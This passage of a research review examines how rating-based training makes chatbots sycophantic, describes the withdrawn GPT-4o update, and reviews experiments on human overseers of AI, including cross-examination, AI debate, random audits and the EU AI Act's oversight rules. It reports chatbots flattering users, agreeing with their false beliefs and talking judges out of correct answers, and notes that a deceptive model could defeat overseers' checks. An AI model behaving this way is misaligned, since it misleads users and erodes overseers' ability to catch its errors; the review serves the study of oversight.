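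By this reasoning, the rater in the example would not make a chatbot more sycophantic if the reward model learned her preferences perfectly, because she chooses the correction in 60% of cases where she starts with a false belief. Training would make the chatbot more sycophantic on questions where raters discovered fewer than half of their mistakes. It is therefore most likely to reinforce misconceptions that few raters think to check.

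Shapira and colleagues also show how training enlarges a small preference. In an idealised version of the process, the chance of giving an answer is proportional to

*p* × e^(*β* × *r*)

where *p* is its chance before training, *r* is its reward and *β* is the strength of the training. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing earns one unit more reward than correcting. With *β* = 1, it will agree 54% of the time after training, and with *β* = 2, 76%. If it had agreed only 1% of the time before training, the figures would be about 3% and 7%. A chatbot that is already confident of the right answer is therefore much less affected.

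Shapira and colleagues measured how common this problem is by adding a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions, or by having the user challenge the chatbot's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

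They then had a chatbot generate several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the chatbot more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This supports their account of how training acts on a biased reward, but they didn't trace the bias to particular raters or to checks those raters had skipped.

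Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. To apply the penalty, a developer must know which beliefs are false, information the skipped checks would have provided. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) suggests scoring answers on an explicit list of criteria instead, because a rater's choice between two answers doesn't reveal the reason for it. If sycophancy is on the list, a developer can see and change how much it contributes to the reward.

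### Belief-matching in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, were among the first to study whether people prefer answers that agree with them by looking at real choices between answers. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset published by Anthropic and used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how each feature affected people's choices with the other features held constant.

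Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of whether people chose it. However, no single feature, including this one, changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model for Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, to select answers or train a model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

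A preference for agreement isn't a fault when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three datasets. They counted agreement as inappropriate if an answer failed to challenge a claim that needed correction or qualification. The datasets were HH-RLHF, which contains crowdworkers' choices and which Sharma and colleagues used; Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by users of a public website; and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries.

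The second column of the table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the pair than the less agreeable. The third shows how much more often the preferred answer, rather than the rejected one, was the only one to agree inappropriately. The last column, calculated from the published figures, covers only pairs in which exactly one answer agreed inappropriately.

| Dataset | Gap for any agreement | Gap for inappropriate agreement | How often people preferred the inappropriate answer |
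|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.6 points | 2.3 points | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 points | 2.0 points | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 points | 0.1 points | 50% |

The gaps for inappropriate agreement are small mainly because the two answers usually didn't differ in this respect. When they did differ, people chose the inappropriate answer at least half the time. In the worked example, the rater chose the wrong answer in 40% of the cases where she had started with a false belief. These percentages suggest that raters did little to discourage inappropriate agreement. They don't show that people wanted it, because the two answers could also differ in length, tone or usefulness.

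The results also varied with the subject. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, people in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the results may differ partly because the projects recruited different people and asked them to judge in different ways.

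An AI grader decided which agreement was inappropriate. In a test on 299 other answers, it matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time, and whenever they disagreed, it was stricter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the three datasets, so they don't know how much sycophancy such small gaps would produce.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

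The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't reveal the problem. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. It had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage.

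The user trial measured people's ratings and how much they used the model, so it had much the same weakness as the new training signal. If people approve of answers that agree with their mistakes, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test of their approval. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model's behaviour, not just whether they liked its answers.

The episode is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product. It doesn't show how much they contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment. The company also noted that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect in a controlled test. Without any new training, putting a short profile of the user before a question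 raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models.

### Other reasons for biased ratings

Researchers have measured a preference for agreement in people's ratings and in reward models, and have shown that optimising for such rewards can increase sycophancy. None of these studies recorded what raters looked up, so it is an inference that skipped checks cause the preference. Shapira and colleagues point out that a rater may choose an agreeing answer because it seems kinder or more supportive, even if she doesn't share the user's belief. A rater with that motive could still prefer the agreeing answer after checking every fact.

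Models can also learn to agree with users from an AI's ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness favoured answers to users that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small model on scores from an AI grader. For each of 20 values, the model agreed inappropriately more often when the instructions emphasised the value than when they emphasised its opposite. The average rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 random values had mixed results. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant instructions can cause sycophancy, but not how often they do.

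People may also miss errors for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about the answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and put errors in some of them. Participants saw the original table alongside each figure, so they could check it without leaving the page.

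Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors than the others, presumably because rejecting a figure took more work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. Participants spent about 55 seconds on each figure, whether it was right or wrong.

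Participants' knowledge limited which errors they could find. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. Beck and colleagues didn't ask what participants believed before seeing the AI's figure, and few probably had any idea of a company's emissions. A model trained on their reviews would therefore learn from the missed errors to repeat an AI's mistakes rather than to agree with its users. An error count based on those reviews would still be too low.

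Shapira and colleagues suggest one way to test whether raters' own beliefs affect their ratings. If people prefer answers that agree with the user because they share the user's misconception, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, as happens with thumbs-up ratings in a chatbot. Separate raters would share fewer of the user's misconceptions, so training on their ratings should produce a less sycophantic model. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this, and the result wouldn't show whether checking answers makes a difference. To test that, researchers could randomly require some raters to look up each answer before they choose. If those raters rewarded fewer wrong answers that agree with the user than the other raters did, skipped checks would explain at least part of the bias.

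## What selective checking does to human oversight of AI

A human overseer's job is to review an AI system's outputs and stop or correct the bad ones, so she should check answers whether or not she agrees with them. If she misses an error, the wrong output takes effect, whereas an error missed by a rater gives a developer slightly worse data. But the overseer's time is limited too, and she often has to choose which answers to check.

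Like other users, an overseer who knows the subject may accept outputs without checking them when they match her own view or, as in one of the Dutch experiments on selective adherence, a stereotype.

An overseer who knows less than the system has a different problem. Suppose a border officer who can't recognise a good forgery reviews the answers of a system that detects forged passports. She has no opinion of her own about a passport for the system to contradict, but she believes the system is usually right. She therefore expects whatever it answers to be true, and if she investigates, she starts out half convinced that it's right.

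Her belief that the system is usually right may be accurate. If the system is right about 95% of passports, she should be about 95% sure of each answer. But she is there to find the 5% it gets wrong, and her belief doesn't help her do that.

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *a*, and the overseer reverses a share *c* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. The final decision is then right with probability

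*a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

She improves on the system only if (1 − *a*) × *c* is greater than *a* × *f*. If the system is right 75% of the time, she must reverse wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which she reverses right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, she must reverse them at more than 19 times that rate.

### Questioning the model

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with overseers who knew little about the subject. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions with help from a GPT-3.5 chatbot. Each question had two options and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave a probability for each option, questioned the chatbot for as long as they liked, and then gave their probabilities again. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right, and they weren't allowed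 to look anything up elsewhere. The instructions suggested ways to cross-examine it, such as resetting the conversation and rephrasing the question. The researchers had chosen each person's questions so that the chatbot got exactly three of the four right when they asked it directly.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the chatbot. They would have reached 75% by copying its direct answers.

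Participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, so *c* was about 38%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they ended up wrong in about 100 of the 576 cases where that answer was right, so *f* was about 18%. They lost the four points because *c* was only about twice *f*, and it had to be more than three times *f* for them to beat the chatbot.

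Even the 38% figure overstates how well participants caught errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In six others, participants learned nothing useful, and in four they seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. In 40 cases, they caught the chatbot contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

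Half of the participants had to read the chatbot's arguments for both options before they questioned it. They deferred to it less, on average multiplying the odds they gave to its direct answer by about three, while the others multiplied them by about five. They were also right more often when the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned test found no clear benefit. Their final probabilities were somewhat less accurate, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to the other group's greater confidence in a chatbot that was usually right.

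### Researching the model's answer

Participants in the first experiment could question only the system they were overseeing. In the second, the screen-recorded experiment, 106 British freelancers could use the internet. Each answered 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. They gave probabilities before and after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and again after about 20 minutes of research. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

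Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. After up to 16 hours of research each, people in both groups did about as well as if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, beating all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison. Still, if people can reach 73% from research alone, those who also had GPT-4's answers might have been expected to do better than either source alone, but they may have mostly stopped using one of the two.

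When GPT-4 was wrong, participants' average confidence in its answer rose after they read it and again after they researched it. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

A search that finds no problem can reasonably make an overseer somewhat more confident in an answer. Suppose she is 75% sure of an answer, and her research would expose a wrong answer 20% of the time. If she finds nothing, she should be 79% sure. If she finds an error, her confidence will drop to zero. Across all wrong answers, her confidence should therefore average about 63% after the research, down from 75%. If she judges her evidence correctly, research should on average make her less confident in wrong answers, however sure she was at the start.

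The freelancers became more confident, so they probably read too much into what they found. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, with people taking support for any of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion. For instance, the example answer in their materials translates several Lojban words one by one before choosing an option, and a reader who confirmed the first few translations might feel she had checked the whole answer.

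However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and online sources on those questions may have been misleading. Even an unbiased person looking up the answers might have moved towards the wrong ones. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to see whether people who never saw GPT-4's answers made the same 12 mistakes. Participants also showed some discernment, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

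The list of research questions may have failed partly because it wasn't very good. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer. One participant used the list to see whether the research "aligned" with GPT-4, found that it did, and accepted a wrong answer. A later batch of participants could earn $15 for each right answer, but they too became more confident in wrong answers.

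An AI's answer may influence overseers before they see it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone who has to judge whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. She can guess what the model will say, she has seen it be right about many other things, and her employer may hope the answer is yes. She would therefore start out believing the answer she is supposed to test.

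### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Earlier research had been more encouraging. In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation for the improvement on one of the two tasks, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest.

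People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had caused the success, longer conversations should perhaps have produced more right answers, so these results fit the simpler explanation. They don't prove it, because people may have talked longer about harder questions.

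It also can't explain the results of the other task, in which people answered questions about a long story without enough time to read it. They could hardly have known the answers already, yet they still did better with the model, and the number of messages made no clear difference.

The simple strategy stops working as models improve. For example, suppose a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and guesses on the other 60, each of which has four options. An older model answers 65% of each group correctly. A newer one correctly answers all 40 that she knows and 51 of the other 60.

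| Right answers out of 100 | Person alone | Model alone | Person answers what she knows and defers on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 55 | 65 | 79 |
| Newer model | 55 | 91 | 91 |

With the older model, she corrects 14 errors without having to judge an argument, because each error contradicts something she knows. With the newer model, she corrects none, because all nine of its errors are on questions where she defers. An experiment with the older model would make her look like a good overseer, though she would have shown only that she knew some things the model didn't.

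Recchia and colleagues' experiments used models from March and June 2023, which are far less capable than current ones. If people reversed a model's right and wrong answers at the rates seen in the first experiment, but the model was right 95% of the time, their final accuracy would be only about 80%. They would probably defer more to a better model, so they would lose less accuracy but also catch fewer of its errors. Newer models may also contradict themselves less, which would remove the clue that helped participants most, but many chatbots now cite sources, which could make some errors easier to find. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people treat a source they think is usually right than of how often they would catch a current model's mistakes.

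### Debate before judges with strong beliefs

Debate between AI systems is meant to help a judge who knows less than the debaters, since each side has a reason to point out the other's errors. The judge also always hears a case against her own view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps judges who hold strong beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. In others, a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for a side the researchers had picked at random.

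| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Single adviser, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Single adviser, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate made both groups more accurate, by about seven points. The single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate, so debate was clearly better than the adviser only for mainstream judges.

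Rahman and colleagues also split the adviser sessions by whether the adviser agreed with the judge's first answer and whether it was right.

| Adviser | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed and was right | 135 | 100% | 90% |
| Agreed and was wrong | 90 | 0% | 19% |
| Contradicted and was right | 83 | 0% | 75% |
| Contradicted and was wrong | 140 | 100% | 49% |

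When the adviser confirmed a mistake, judges kept it 81% of the time, even though they could ask the adviser questions. About 73 of the judges' 179 final errors came from these false confirmations, and about 71 came from false conflicts, in which the adviser talked a judge out of a right answer. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but judges gave way in about 60% of the sessions where the adviser contradicted them. They gave way 75% of the time when the adviser was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong, so it talked them out of about half of the right answers it argued against.

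Debate seems to have helped mainstream judges mainly by protecting their right answers. They went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of adviser sessions, and from wrong to right in about 15.5% of each. Judges corrected roughly 43% of their initial mistakes in debates, compared with 9% when the adviser agreed with their mistake and 78% when it rightly contradicted them. In a debate, a judge who is wrong hears both the case against her view and a capable defence of it.

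Comparing debate with a single adviser probably makes debate look more useful than it would be in practice. An adviser that argues for a random side is right only half the time, so judges who defer to it are too. Chatbots normally give the answer they rate most likely, and it is hard to do better than deferring to one that is right 75% of the time, as Recchia and colleagues' participants found. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges who simply saw a leading model's own preferred answer.

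Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar study with newer debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each of the 507 participants judged only one case. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed, which made them more likely to answer a specific question about the topic incorrectly.

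Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among those who had a single adviser, again arguing for an assigned side, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although they became more confident. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the percentages imply a group of only about 92 people, and in a group that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the improvement may also have come from an unusually low starting point, because people who were guessing would tend to score closer to 50% when they guessed again.

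Combining several people's votes, with more weight given to confident voters, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting groups discuss the debate before deciding gave no further benefit.

Using AI judges to avoid human bias has had mixed results. In Rahman and colleagues' study, copies of GPT-4o that imitated the human participants were right after 78.5% of debates, more often than the participants themselves. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it answered 13% of the specific questions correctly before the debate and 8% after.

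### Physicians who didn't use the evidence

Debate and research both depend on the overseer finding or recognising evidence against the system. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians saw that evidence without having to look for it. They imagined treating 60 patients with a rare, fictitious disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

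The patients' labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

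| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians gave the drug more often to patients the AI had labelled as highly sensitive, and kept believing it worked better for them. In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions helped make the labels look right. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. A physician who compared recoveries in the two groups would see the difference the AI had led her to expect. To find the mistake, she had to compare recoveries only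 among the patients she had treated.

In the second experiment, she also had to notice that untreated patients did just as well. With only sixty patients, chance could make a useless drug look slightly helpful, but an average rating of 68 is far higher than that. Part of the error may come from how physicians understood the question. In both experiments, their ratings for the highly sensitive group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. They may have reported that figure without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. This wouldn't explain why they rated the drug about 20 points lower for the other group, even though treated patients in both groups recovered equally often.

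In the first experiment, physicians' trust in the AI had no detectable effect on how they used the drug. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been partly sensible, because physicians learn to work within established classifications and weren't told whether this one had been tested. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in a version that didn't attribute the labels to an AI. The physicians may therefore have been responding more to an official-looking label than to an AI.

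These physicians began with no belief about the patients, which matters for oversight. They got one from the AI and acted on it in ways that made it hard to disprove. A real physician would know more about her patients and the disease, which could help her notice the mistake. But she would see the outcomes later and less clearly, and she couldn't withhold a promising drug just to test a label.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers

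European law will soon rely on people in much the same position as these physicians. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override an output, and stay aware of automation bias. The text published by the European Commission describes this bias as a tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

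These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in *Article 113* of the Act. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Warning overseers may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the model was sometimes wrong, and they still became more confident in its wrong answers. That warning was about the model's mistakes rather than people's tendency to over-rely on it, but an overseer given either warning still wouldn't know which answers to doubt. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of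 automation bias. For instance, a provider can warn overseers about the bias, but their employer decides how much time they get for each case.

It is less clear whether the article covers errors that the overseer shares with the system. Suppose a recruiter believes that people with gaps in their employment history make poor employees, and a system has learned the same thing from past hiring decisions. The system rejects an applicant with a two-year gap, and she agrees. On a narrow reading, she hasn't relied on the output, because she would have rejected the applicant anyway. A warning about automation bias might reassure her, since she did form her own opinion. On a broader reading, she over-relied on the system if she treated its agreement as a reason not to look further. The wording allows the broader reading, but over-reliance would be hard to prove because her decision is the same either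 way.

Other parts of Article 14 may do more. The article requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively, and an overseer who misses every error that matches her own mistaken beliefs is arguably not effective. The duty to help her understand the system's limitations could also include telling her where it tends to make the same mistakes as people. But a provider would first have to know where those mistakes occur, and it can't learn this from records of overrides or users' error reports, because both omit errors that nobody noticed.

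The article goes further for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match from one unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule applies even when nobody doubts the match. As with adding more raters, though, it helps much less if the same resemblance misleads both people. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

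## Ways to get agreeing answers checked

Many remedies mainly help with answers that already look doubtful, and answers that agree with the user seldom do. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches is an exception. This section judges each remedy by whether it leads people to check more of the answers they agree with. Remedies can change what prompts a check, protect the belief a user held before seeing the answer, keep that belief out of the check, or make checking easier.

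### Random audits

The simplest remedy is to let chance decide which answers to check. A traveller could roll a die after each chatbot answer and look the answer up whenever she rolls a six. Because the roll doesn't depend on her beliefs, she would check answers that agree with them at the same rate as answers that contradict them.

The drawback is that she would find fewer errors for the same effort. In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot answers, users made 250 checks, mostly of contradicting answers, and found 43 errors, only 7 of them in agreeing answers. If they had checked 250 answers at random, they would have found about 33 errors, including about 18 in agreeing answers. The developer would also have had a fair estimate of the overall error rate, about 13% (33 out of 250).

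*PaperAnchor* (2026) used a random audit to measure how often AI writers get numbers wrong. The researchers drew 300 of the 1,192 numbers that the AI had added or changed in 40 drafts. They did this before looking at any automated checker's conclusions, so nobody's suspicions could affect the sample. Two AI models then audited each number against the raw data. They agreed that 13 of the 300 (about 4%) were wrong and disagreed about another 9. A random audit makes sure that someone checks the sampled answers, but that person can still miss errors. A human checker who recomputed all 13 agreed errors passed 6 of them, in three cases because the checker accepted written entries in a results file as evidence.

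Audits also need to be large when errors are rare. If a share *q* of answers is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one error is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether organisations still understand the research their AI systems produce. It calculates that if a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. At the 4% error rate in the audit of AI writers, 17 checks would have only a 50% chance of finding an error, and a 99% chance would take 113 checks.

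Organisations can mix random checks with checks of suspicious items, as the proposal for comprehension audits suggests. The best split depends on where the errors are, which a small audit of both suspicious and other items can show. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited 350 LinkedIn records that an AI model had sorted, including records it hadn't flagged. The researchers estimated that 91% of the bias in their statistical results came from records the model should have flagged but didn't, though it could plausibly have been as low as 58%. An audit of the flagged records alone would have missed this. When they added a rule about location to the model's labels, the share fell to about half, so it made sense to audit both groups.

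An audit might also change how much people check at other times, if they learn its result. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how a misleading error rate affected a Claude model that reviewed drafts by looking up lines in company accounts. When the true error rate was 30% but the researchers told the model it was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. People may react differently. But a user who assumes that nearly all agreeing answers are right, and learns from an audit that a tenth are wrong, would have a reason to check them even without doubting any particular one.

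Random selection is the only remedy here certain to put agreeing answers forward for checking, if people follow it. None of these audits recorded what people believed beforehand, so they don't show whether people check a randomly chosen answer as carefully when they agree with it as when they disagree.

### Showing the model's uncertainty

A chatbot can also prompt users to check its answers by showing how unsure it is. In principle, this could work even when an answer agrees with the user's beliefs, because the warning doesn't depend on the user's own doubts.

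*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared three such displays. Each of the 192 participants judged AI answers to eight medical questions, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step in the reasoning, and a third saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty display. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web.

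| Display | Searched more when the AI was wrong? | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No clear difference | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | Yes, by their own account (51% against 40%) | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each step | Yes, in the logs (34% against 16%) | 67% | 65% |
| Shaded words | No clear difference | 73% | 65% |

The scores for each step seem to have directed people's searches well, but mostly by leading them to check fewer right answers. People who saw the scores searched on 25% of questions overall, compared with 34% for people with no display. When the AI was wrong, they searched about as often as the group with no display did across all questions. Some said they hadn't checked because the tool had already summarised everything important. Shaded words didn't direct searches at all, and people who saw them agreed with the AI more often.

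None of the displays made people's final answers clearly more accurate. The questions were hard, and the model's confidence scores for its own answers were often too high. Overconfident scores matter most when the user and the model share a mistake. If a misconception is common in the texts a model learned from, the model may repeat it without any sign of doubt, and the display would reassure users who need a warning. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because it didn't record participants' answers before they saw the AI's.

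People may also misread a confidence score. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, who understood such scores in several ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked, saying, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A high score on an agreeing answer removes any reason such a user still had to check it.

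Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label or percentage, some with sources, and some with neither. People rated answers marked high-confidence slightly more accurate than those marked low-confidence (3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale). Whether the answer was right made almost exactly the same difference. The type of indicator slightly affected trust, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were more sceptical of medical answers, whatever the indicator.

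The experiment measured what participants thought of the chatbot, not whether they checked its answers. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, nearly everyone said they checked some answers, but only 14 said they always checked. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the list of checking methods. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they checked only when something seemed obviously false. People who follow that rule will rarely check an answer they already believe, unless an indicator gives them another reason to.

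### Answering before seeing the AI

Another remedy is to have people record an answer before they see the AI's, as in the NHS workflow described earlier. This can reveal some conflicts that would otherwise look like agreement. Suppose a radiologist would have seen nothing wrong on an X-ray, but she glances at the AI's label and becomes convinced there is a shadow on the lung. Unless she recorded her own answer first, she and the AI will seem to have agreed, even to her.

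In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea with members of the public as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept advice. Other designs showed the AI's answer only on request or after a delay. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues report in *Who Goes First?* (2022) that people in the 2021 experiment relied less on wrong advice when they answered first. They write that forcing functions as a class improve performance but take more time.

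Fogliato and colleagues ran a test with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions together with the X-ray, and eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. For every finding, radiologists could also say that they would want a colleague's opinion. The study is unusual in showing how often people wanted a check when they agreed with the AI.

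| Wanted a second opinion when | Saw the AI straight away | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Both the radiologist and the AI reported the finding | 1% | 3% |
| Only the radiologist reported it | 11% | 6% |
| Only the AI reported it | 2% | 1% |

Radiologists who answered first spread their requests for second opinions more evenly, with more on findings the AI had confirmed and fewer on findings where it disagreed. But the first row is weak evidence. Each percentage has a standard error of about one point, so the difference could easily be chance, and ticking a box in an experiment is easier than interrupting a colleague. Even if the effect is real, 97% of the confirmed findings would still have gone unchecked.

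Answering first also seems to have made the radiologists less willing to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with their provisional diagnosis, they changed it only 5% of the time, although the AI was more accurate than they were. On the findings that radiologists agree about most easily, those who answered first were right more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%), but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups, at 90% and 91%. Answering first didn't take noticeably longer, but the radiologists who did so found the AI less useful.

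Experts in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that grades teaching videos, were similarly slow to revise their own ratings. They rejected 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in the AI's output and 10% of its correct output. But they revised their own ratings in only 17% of cases where the AI was right and 21% where it was wrong. Some of their ratings must have matched the AI's already, so reluctance to revise only partly explains these low figures. Still, the results suggest that noticing a problem and changing one's answer are separate steps. A newer experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), extends the approach to AI-assisted writing and measures trust, overreliance and perceived critical thinking.

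Writing down an answer first does little to help a person who starts with the same mistake as the AI. If the traveller writes "no visa" and the chatbot gives the same wrong answer, the match may make her more confident than if she had written nothing.

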